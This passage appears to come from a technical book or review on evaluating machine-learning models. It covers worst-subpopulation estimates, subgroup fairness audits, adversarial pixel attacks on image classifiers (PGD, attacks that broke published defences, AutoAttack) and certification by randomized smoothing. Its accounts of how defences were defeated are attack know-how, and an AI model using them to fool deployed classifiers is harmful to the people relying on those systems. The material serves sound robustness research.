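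A test set gives the loss on each person but not $\mu(Z)$, the expected loss for people with the same attributes. If the attributes defined only five large cells, an analyst could estimate $\mu(Z)$ by averaging the losses within each cell. But when they include age, weight and a range of genetic markers, nearly every patient has a unique combination, so there are too few matching patients to average over. Ranking patients by their actual losses instead would make the model look worse than it is, because many of the largest losses would be due to chance.

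The estimator therefore has two stages. First, the analyst splits the test data and uses one part to train a second model, $\hat\mu$, to predict the first model's loss from $Z$. Any standard regression method will do; Li, Namkoong and Xia used gradient-boosted decision trees. The analyst then applies $\hat\mu$ to the other part and averages the highest fraction $\alpha$ of the predictions. The parts swap roles, and the final estimate is the average over all rounds.

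The full version adds a correction for mistakes in $\hat\mu$. If $n$ is the number of people in the second part, $\ell_i$ is the actual loss on person $i$ and $\hat q$ is the cut-off for the predicted tail, the correction is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i:\ \hat\mu(Z_i)\,\ge\,\hat q}\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)\big).$$

The correction replaces the predicted losses in the tail with the actual ones, so the corrected estimate is close to the average actual loss of the people the second model ranked worst. If the second model misses a pattern in the errors, it ranks the wrong people worst, and their average loss is lower than that of the worst subpopulation. The estimate then makes the model being evaluated look safer than it is.

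Li, Namkoong and Xia prove that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it does for an ordinary average, even if the second model's error shrinks more slowly. With enough data, an analyst can compute a confidence interval for the estimate using the normal distribution. This result assumes that the second model's predictions converge to $\mu$. Another theorem drops the assumption and holds at any sample size, but its error bound includes the distance between $\mu$ and the best model of the chosen type. This distance does not shrink with more data, and nobody can measure it directly because $\mu$ is unobserved. The bound is also proportional to $1/\alpha$, so it doubles when the share $\alpha$ halves. Li, Namkoong and Xia conjecture that this difficulty is fundamental, since a smaller share leaves less data about the tail.

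### Drug doses and satellite images

One test used records of 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Earlier researchers had found that, on average, a linear model predicted the dose as well as more complicated models. Li, Namkoong and Xia checked whether this also held for the worst subpopulations. They let $Z$ include every recorded feature, from demographics to genetic markers, and compared two linear methods with two based on decision trees.

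The simple linear model closely matched the others at every subpopulation size down to 5% of patients, so the worst-case comparison gave no reason to prefer a more complicated model. All four models did badly on the worst 5% of patients, with losses up to six times the average. The analysis used 5% because that was the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

In the other test, four models sorted satellite images into 62 types of land use, and their ranking by average performance differed from their ranking by performance on the worst subpopulation. Three of the models had first learned from ordinary labelled photographs. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the original CLIP model with those of a copy trained further on satellite images. Li, Namkoong and Xia estimated $W_\alpha$ on 11,483 images taken up to 2013, with $Z$ consisting of location, region,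 year and cloud cover. They then checked the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, to 2013 | Loss, 2016–18 | Accuracy, 2016–18 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 61% | 2.84 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 61% | 3.50 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 59% | 2.94 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 3.55 | 53% | 31% |

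DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on the older images, but CLIP WiSE-FT had a substantially lower loss on the worst subpopulations, and the gap widened as the subpopulations got smaller. CLIP WiSE-FT also did best on the later images, so the worst-subpopulation estimate identified the better model without any data from that period.

This is one comparison of four models, and Li, Namkoong and Xia included CLIP because earlier work had found it robust. They adjusted the confidence of CLIP's predictions until its average loss matched DenseNet ERM's. Because that loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, the adjustment may explain part of CLIP's advantage in the tail. It cannot explain CLIP's higher accuracy on later images, because it doesn't change the top-ranked answer.

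### Why the choice of attributes decides the answer

When Li, Namkoong and Xia added the correct label to $Z$, the estimated worst-case loss rose sharply for every model, because the subpopulations defined by $Z$ could now be made up of the hardest types of land use.

Taken to the extreme, this makes the bound meaningless. Suppose $Z$ contains so much information that it determines whether the model errs. Then $\mu(Z)$ is 1 for everyone the model gets wrong and 0 for everyone else. If the model's overall error rate is $e$, the worst subpopulation includes all the mistakes and fills up the remaining space with correct answers:

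$$W_\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

If $Z$ consists of the full input and the correct label, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, then an average error of 5% means a worst-case error of 25% at $\alpha = 20\%$. This is true whether the mistakes all fall on one group of patients or are scattered at random, so the worst-case error adds no information to the average.

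At the other extreme, if $Z$ contains no information, every subpopulation has the average error. In the example with five cells, the worst 20% therefore has an error rate of 10% if $Z$ contains no information, 30% if it identifies the cells, and 50% if it determines the mistakes.

The chest X-rays show how hard it is to choose something in between. If $Z$ were age and sex, the bound would not cover patients without a chest drain, because nobody could select them by age and sex. If $Z$ were the X-ray itself, the bound would cover them, but an image that clearly shows whether the lung has collapsed also nearly determines whether the classifier is wrong, so the bound would be close to $e/\alpha$. A useful bound needs attributes that describe the groups people care about but omit most of the detail that distinguishes individual patients. Li, Namkoong and Xia acknowledge that the method can be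 too conservative, and suggest limiting it to subpopulations whose members resemble one another.

### Limits on auditing many groups

One way to limit the subpopulations is to allow only those that a simple rule can describe. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, explain why checking one attribute at a time is not enough. If a population is split evenly by race and sex, a classifier that accepts exactly the black men and the white women accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but none of the black women.

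They propose checking every group in a large, structured collection, such as all combinations of the recorded attributes. The collection cannot include every conceivable group, because one conceivable group is the set of people the model misclassifies, and every imperfect model fails on that group. Thirty yes-or-no attributes give over a billion combinations, but this isn't mainly a data problem, because the sample needed to estimate all the error rates at once grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

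The obstacle is computation. A group with an unusually high error rate amounts to a rule that predicts where the model errs. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which an algorithm must find a rule that predicts labels at least slightly better than a trivial guess, even if no rule fits them exactly. This is known to be hard in the worst case, even for rules as simple as "female and over 60", so no efficient algorithm is likely to succeed on every dataset. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that even deciding whether a harmed group exists, without identifying it, is hard.

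In practice, standard learning methods often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. For example, Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to audit a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. Such a search is incomplete, so finding no harmed group does not show that none exists. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* offers a partial solution for data that follow certain well-behaved distributions. If the data pass a test for such a distribution and the audit finds no significant harm, the auditor can guarantee that the classifier is fair to the groups in the collection.

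The method of Li, Namkoong and Xia has the same difficulty, because its second model also has to learn where the first one makes errors.

A more basic limit comes from having a finite sample, and no amount of computing can remove it. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider a doctor who tells each patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 units. Existing methods can make such ranges correct for 95% of patients overall, whatever the distribution of the data. But the ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients. Ideally, each range would have a 95% chance of being right for patients with exactly the same characteristics as the one receiving it.

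Earlier researchers had proved that no useful method can promise this without assumptions about the data. If characteristics such as weight vary continuously, a sample almost never includes anyone who matches a new patient exactly. The data then can't rule out that such patients respond quite differently, and a method that allows for this must give ranges of infinite average length. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that similar results hold for estimating a conditional mean such as $\mu(z)$.

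Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, that the ranges be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to make the ranges much wider, so that they are right for 99.5% of patients overall. Even if all the failures fell in one group with 10% of the patients, that group's failure rate would be at most 0.5/10, or 5%, by the same arithmetic as $e/\alpha$. They proved that no method can do substantially better if it must cover every possible group without assumptions. They also showed that the ranges can be narrower if they only have to be right for a limited collection of groups, such as patients similar to a given one.

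### Bounds that hold for a whole list of groups

If auditors can list the groups, they can get a stronger kind of result. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method for bounding the model's performance in each group so that all the bounds hold at once with a chosen probability. The method requires only the model's predictions on data it was not trained on.

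Ordinary 95% confidence intervals would not be enough, because each has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so about three of 58 would miss on average. Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing repeatedly from the existing sample with replacement. For each redrawn sample, they compute how much every group's result differs from its original value, scale the difference to allow for the group's size, and record the largest. The 95th percentile of these maxima determines the margin for every group. Results for small groups fluctuate most, so without the scaling these groups would either make the method fail or get margins too wide to be useful.

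The list can even be infinite if it is simple enough, such as the list of all age ranges. But the probability is exact only in large samples. In simulations with a target of 90%, all the bounds held in 82% to 84% of trials with 100 data points and 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès applied their methods to COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The data covered 6,781 people, in groups defined by race, sex and age (58 groups according to the paper's introduction, 48 according to a later section). They looked for groups in which people who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk at a rate more than 5 percentage points above average. They used a weaker guarantee for these flags, limiting the expected share of false flags to 10%, because they consider wrongly reporting a disparity less harmful than wrongly ruling one out. The method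 flagged younger black defendants and nearly every group under 25.

The developers of COMPAS had argued that a fairer measure is how often people labelled high-risk reoffend. Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that this rate was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones, so a high-risk label was no less accurate for black defendants. Among smaller groups, they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 because their rates were at least 5 points below average. A model can therefore be certified on one measure of error and still fail on another.

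They also object to worst-case figures like $W_\alpha$, arguing that the worst case over a mathematically convenient set is unlikely to resemble the changes a model will meet in use. Their approach instead lets a user look up a bound for each group or change in the population as it arises. However, the user has to specify the collection of groups and changes, while $W_\alpha$ also covers combinations of attributes that nobody thought to list.

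### False alarms in searches of tabular data

An auditor who does not know which groups to list can search for them, but a large search finds apparent failures by chance. If a model is equally good everywhere and an auditor tests 1,000 groups at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look significantly worse than average.

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches tables of data for groups on which a classifier's AUC is unusually low. Each group is defined by up to four conditions, such as "female and married". The program skips branches of the search that cannot contain a worse group than those already found, which cut one search of US census data from about 20 hours to 12 minutes.

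To remove false alarms, SubROC searches one part of the data and tests the groups it finds on another. For each group found, the test draws 1,000 random groups with the same size and mix of correct labels, and counts how many do at least as badly. A standard correction then makes the threshold stricter to allow for the number of groups tested. The full version also favours large groups with a balanced mix of labels. The table compares it with a basic search that returns the five groups with the lowest AUC.

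| Dataset | Rows | Basic search: average group size | Basic search: significant groups | Full version: average group size | Full version: significant groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 25 | 1 of 5 | 6,753 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 27 | 0 of 5 | 6,492 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 22 | 0 of 5 | 311 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 24 | 0 of 5 | 1,506 | 38 of 100 |
| Approval | 690 | 29 | 0 of 5 | none returned | 0 of 41 |

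The average sizes for the full version are for its top five significant groups. Only one of the basic search's 25 groups passed the test. On Adult, a dataset about income, the basic search's groups had an AUC 0.92 below the overall figure on average, but they contained only about 27 people each. The full version's top five groups were only 0.06 below, and all five passed.

A group that fails the test may still be a real weakness that the sample is too small to confirm. Siegl and colleagues report that the test discarded almost every group when the search data had fewer than 2,500 rows. When they planted a severe weakness in a group of 54 people, the full version ranked that group at the top when searching by AUC but missed it when using two other performance measures.

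*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) reduces the number of tests instead. Testing every possible age cutoff to see whether a model's errors depend on age would add a chance of a false alarm with each test. FairTree's faster version sorts people by age and keeps a running total of each error's difference from the average. This total fluctuates randomly around zero if age is irrelevant, but if the errors change at some age, it drifts steadily away from zero until that age and then returns. A single test of the total's largest distance from zero therefore covers every cutoff. FairTree still tests several attributes, so it divides the significance threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction).

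Debelak compared FairTree with SliceLine, an earlier search tool whose results depend on a threshold the user sets. In simulations with 100 cases and no real differences between groups, SliceLine raised a false alarm in 94.3% of trials at a sensitive setting, compared with 2.0% for FairTree's faster version. At its default setting, SliceLine raised no false alarms but missed every real difference.

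FairTree detected real differences much more often when they affected larger groups. In simulations with 500 cases and a fixed difference in error, the faster version detected the difference in 99.9% of trials when it affected half of the cases, 90.8% when it affected 100, and 31.5% when it affected 50.

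## Small pixel changes to images, found by search and ruled out by proof

A model can have a low error rate on every large subpopulation and still misclassify a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers have studied such changes mainly on two public image collections. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and ships, and has a test set of 10,000 images. ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual specification is that the model must assign a test image's correct label to every image within a certain distance of it.

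A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this specification holds. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. On CIFAR-10, the most common limit lets each colour value change by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist such changes, includes an ordinary classifier for comparison. That classifier labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but none after an attack within this limit.

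### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier is enough to show the effect. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who wants to lower the score reduces the numbers with positive weights and increases the others, each by 8/255. The score then falls by

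$$\frac{8}{255}\sum_{i=1}^{3072}|w_i| = \frac{8}{255}\times 3072\times 0.01 \approx 0.96.$$

Each change moves the score by only about 0.0003, but together they are enough to make the model label a cat with a score of 0.9 as something else. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.017. Random noise therefore seldom reveals this kind of failure, and finding one requires knowing whether to raise or lower each number.

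### Following the gradient

In a neural network, the effect of changing one colour value depends on all the others, so colour values don't have fixed weights as they do in the linear example. An attacker with access to the model can instead compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value increases. For very small changes to the image, these rates play the same role as the linear weights. The simplest attack changes every value by the full allowed amount, in the direction that the gradient indicates will raise the loss. This can fail because the gradient may change over such a large step.

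Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update rule is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(m(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\nabla_x\,\ell$ is the gradient of the loss, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Despite its name, the method moves towards a higher loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any colour value that is more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit. Attackers often run the search from several random starting points within the limit.

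A search like this can get stuck at an image that has a higher loss than its close neighbours but a much lower loss than the worst image allowed. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at images that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that a few isolated images with a much higher loss could exist and that gradient search would have trouble finding them.

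They used the same search to build a defence called adversarial training. At each step of training, PGD looks for the worst allowed version of every image, and the model then learns from those versions. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\delta$ for the change to the image, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le 8/255} \ell(m_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

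Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under attack. RobustBench, which uses stronger attacks, lists the method at 44.04%, so years of improved attacks have lowered the figure only slightly.

### Published defences that failed

Most other defences of the period did not last as well. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Their designers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a proof. Seven of them worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, but images that the model misclassified still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partly, reducing it to 55%.

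The gradients failed for three reasons, and each had a remedy. Some defences first cleaned up the image with an operation that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran this operation as normal but computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged, which is nearly true of any operation that preserves what a picture shows. Other defences altered the image at random, so the gradient differed each time, and the attackers averaged it over many random draws. In a few defences, the calculation was so long that the gradient became tiny or enormous, so the attackers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables.

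Athalye and colleagues also listed tests for detecting a failing search. PGD should do better than a single step, attacks that use no gradient, or 100,000 random changes. An attacker who can change the image without limit should succeed every time. Adversarial training passed these tests, and was one of two defences out of the nine that did not depend on broken gradients.

After this, researchers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked 13 defences selected from recent conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The developers of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked,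 and the developers of the other did not reply.

Almost all of the 13 defences had already passed an adaptive attack by their own developers. Tramèr and colleagues broke them without new techniques, using attacks simpler than the developers' own. Many developers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and used it unchanged on their own. Others had searched for inputs that maximised the wrong quantity, one that could reach its maximum without causing a misclassification. Some had combined their defence with adversarial training but trained against a weak attack, and the result was less robust than adversarial training alone.

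One of the 13, *k*-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless. On the RobustBench leaderboard, a model with this defence has 18.50% accuracy under a standard set of attacks. Running two of those attacks with more restarts reduces its accuracy to 7.40%. According to the leaderboard, an adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of a different model with the same defence to 0.16%.

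### A standard set of attacks

Developers who test their own defences have little reason to search hard for attacks that break them, and their results depend on how well they tune those attacks. To address both problems, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of attacks that needs no tuning.

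They first corrected two weaknesses of PGD. One is its fixed step size, since large steps are good for exploring and small ones for refining. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the allowed change. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step and resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

The other weakness is the loss. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. If the model is extremely confident, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient to zero. A developer can cause this without changing a single decision, by multiplying all the class scores by a large constant. In one published CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant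 made the same attack far more effective. Their alternative loss is

$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses, then an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and finally an attack that queries the model up to 5,000 times without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the papers had reported for all but two models, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models.

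Models still often have higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), researchers still widely consider AutoAttack the most reliable test.

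Tramèr and colleagues had argued the same year that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Croce and Hein did not claim otherwise, and called AutoAttack a minimal test. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack to rank models, excludes those that behave randomly or run an optimisation procedure on each image, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

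These corrections have determined which model ranks first on CIFAR-10. The top model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images and keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack. A modified version of this model, called MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that took the modification into account reduced this to 73.10%. The accuracy of another MeanSparse model fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, and that of a model based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

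Progress on this benchmark has slowed. In late 2020, the best figure in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* was 65.87%, about eight points below the current record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the 2024 model first in June 2026. The slowdown may partly reflect a lack of new entries, since the newest of the 98 models that *VanillaBench* counted for this limit in July 2026 dated from 2024.

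### Randomized smoothing

Even if many attacks fail, another might succeed. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) offer a proof instead. They build a new classifier around the network, and its answers can change only gradually as the image changes. This lets them certify it from outputs alone, without analysing the inside of the network.

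The new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, adds random noise to the image many times, runs the original network on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each colour value changes by an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the original network is $f$, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c], \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

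Its guarantee covers changes measured by the $\ell_2$ distance between two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to their values. The per-value limit above applies to the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any one value. Neither symbol is related to the loss $\ell$. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ limit of 1 can change one colour value from black to full brightness, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

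Suppose the network classifies a share $p$ of the noisy copies of an image as "cat", with $p$ above one half. An attacker who shifts the image by $\delta$ also shifts all its noisy copies by $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues work out how far the "cat" share could then fall by finding the network consistent with $p$ for which it falls the most.

That network would answer "cat" for the noisy copies whose likelihood falls by the largest factor when the cloud moves by $\delta$. These are the copies furthest in the direction opposite to $\delta$, and their position at right angles to $\delta$ makes no difference. The worst network therefore divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ and answers "cat" on the side the cloud is leaving.

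Only the position along $\delta$ now matters, so the problem has one dimension. Before the shift, this position follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. For "cat" to have probability $p$, the boundary must be at $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. After the shift, the mean is $\|\delta\|$, the $\ell_2$ length of the change, and the probability of "cat" is

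$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that the expression in brackets must be above zero. The certified radius is therefore

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. After a shift of length 1, at least 63% of the noisy copies would still be classified as "cat". The radius would be 0.64 if only 90% of the original image's noisy copies were classified as "cat", and 0.13 if only 60% were.

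The formula holds for every network, and no formula using only $p$ can guarantee a larger radius, because the worst network in the derivation changes its answer just beyond this one. A real network is probably less fragile, so its true radius is usually larger.

In practice $p$ is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class, then another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its probability. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, so the resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

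### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a model labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. When Cohen and colleagues published their method, smoothing was the only approach that had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. On 500 test images, they achieved a certified accuracy of 49% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3.

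More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The smoothed classifier labelled about 67% of the unaltered images correctly with $\sigma = 0.25$, and about 44% with $\sigma = 1$. An ordinary network does badly on noisy images because it has never trained on any, so Cohen and colleagues had to train theirs with noise added.

Later researchers avoided this by removing the noise before classification. The proof holds for any $f$, so it also covers a denoiser followed by a classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. This is a type of image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. They placed it before an existing classifier, without training either model further, and certified 71% of ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best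 result by any method.

The denoiser makes mistakes, however. If $\varepsilon$ is the noise divided by $\sigma$ and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the denoiser's estimate of it, the cleaned image is

$$\hat x = x + \sigma(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon),$$

so the error grows with $\sigma$ and the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to cope with this. They used a search much like PGD to find the noise whose removal confused the classifier most, and trained it on the results. They report the best certified accuracy so far on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a collection of handwritten digits.

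*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) compared methods that remove noise from the image in one step with methods that use several. The extra steps added randomness, which systematically lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

### The cost of sampling

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. At that rate, the 50,000 images in the usual test set would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, a figure that *RRISE* (2026) also gives. *RRISE* replaces most of the sampling with a second network that predicts the result, and uses a separate set of images to correct for the network's errors. Guarantees from this kind of correction normally hold for a chosen share of images from the same source, not for each image, so an attacker who can choose the image may be able to pick one for which the guarantee fails. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing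 for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduced the computation enough to run certification on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, with 10,000 samples per image.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ noisy copies get the same answer, the true probability might be slightly below 1. With an allowed error rate of $a$, the best available lower bound on it is $a^{1/n}$, so no certificate can exceed

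$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\big(a^{1/n}\big).$$

For 100,000 samples and an error rate of 0.1%, the largest radius that can be certified is about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 for $\sigma = 0.25$. This is why Hedayatnia and colleagues report zero certified accuracy for handwritten digits at that noise level and a radius of 1. Taking more samples helps very little, since raising the limit to $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million.

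With few samples, the cap can determine the radius. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to language models that detect attacks in network traffic, with only 200 samples per case. At $\sigma = 0.25$, this limits the radius to about 0.45. On one of its datasets, the median radius was 0.456, and it doubled each time $\sigma$ doubled, exactly as the cap does. So for at least half of the cases in that dataset, the number of samples limited the radius, and more samples would have given a larger one.

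The certificate covers an ideal smoothed classifier, which can't be run because it needs infinitely many noisy copies of the image. A working system might use 100, and must decline to answer when the vote is close. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' system declined 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000. They point out that an attacker, even one limited to changes within the certified radius, could make it decline much more often by bringing the vote close to a tie.

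A certificate also depends on a correct proof. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (September 2026) examines a published method that discards some noisy copies before counting the votes. The method's theorem uses each label's share of the copies that remain, but its proof uses the share of all copies that both remain and get that label, so the radii calculated from the theorem are unproven. For example, if the method kept 40% of the copies and 99% of those were classified as "cat", the theorem would use 99% where the proof supports 39.6%.

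### What a radius means for a large image

An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 covers less on a large image than on a small one. A typical ImageNet input has 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, each can move by only

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\times 255 \approx 0.33$$

brightness steps before the total exceeds the radius. Image files store whole steps, so the certificate does not even cover making the entire photograph one step brighter. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values, the same radius allows about 2.3 steps each.

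To cover every change of up to 8 steps per value on CIFAR-10, the $\ell_2$ radius must be 1.74. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a radius that large requires the classifier to give the same answer on all but about one in 4,000 noisy copies. RobustBench's limit for ImageNet is 4 steps per value, which corresponds to a radius of 6.1, about twice the largest radius for which Cohen and colleagues listed a result.

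Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so a photograph 224 pixels wide should remain recognisable with four times as much noise as the same photograph at 56 pixels. The certified radius can then be four times as large. But the larger photograph has 16 times as many values, so changing every value by the same amount also moves the image four times as far. Increasing the resolution therefore at best leaves the guaranteed change per value the same. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) mentions a series of negative results about smoothing, along with attempts to certify regions of other shapes with other kinds of noise.

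### The gap between attacked and certified accuracy

Because of this difference in distances, Carlini and colleagues' 71% is not comparable with the leaderboard's 73.71%. A fair comparison needs the same images and the same limit. RobustBench gives a proven figure for only one of its CIFAR-10 models, a small network that its developers trained to be easy to verify. The proof calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that the allowed changes could produce. All figures in the table are for changes of up to 8 steps per colour value.

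| Model | Correct on unaltered images | Correct after attack | Proven correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 94.78% | 0.0% | none listed |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% | none listed |
| Small network trained for verification | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| Leaderboard's best | 93.68% | 73.71% | none listed |

The small network's robust accuracy must lie between 32.24% and 32.64%. Both the attacks and the proof failed on 40 of the 10,000 test images, or 0.4%. Each of these images may have a counterexample that the attacks missed, or it may be safe but beyond what this proof can show.

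For the leaderboard's best model, the same uncertainty applies to all 7,371 images that survived the attacks, so strictly its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 73.71%. The leaderboard's history suggests that it is near the top of that range. RobustBench also lists results from a further, more compute-intensive attack on several ordinary adversarially trained networks, which lowered their accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The large corrections were to models with unusual components that interfere with gradients, and the best model has no such components. But most of these attacks follow gradients, so they could all miss the isolated counterexamples that Mądry and colleagues could not rule out.

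On RobustBench's list, a user who wants a guarantee has to accept a much less accurate model. The small network with a proof gets fewer than half of the unaltered images right, while the best model gets nearly three quarters right even under the strongest known attacks. Other networks may have better proven figures, because RobustBench concentrates on defences tested by attack.

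## Beating a superhuman Go program and trying to repair it

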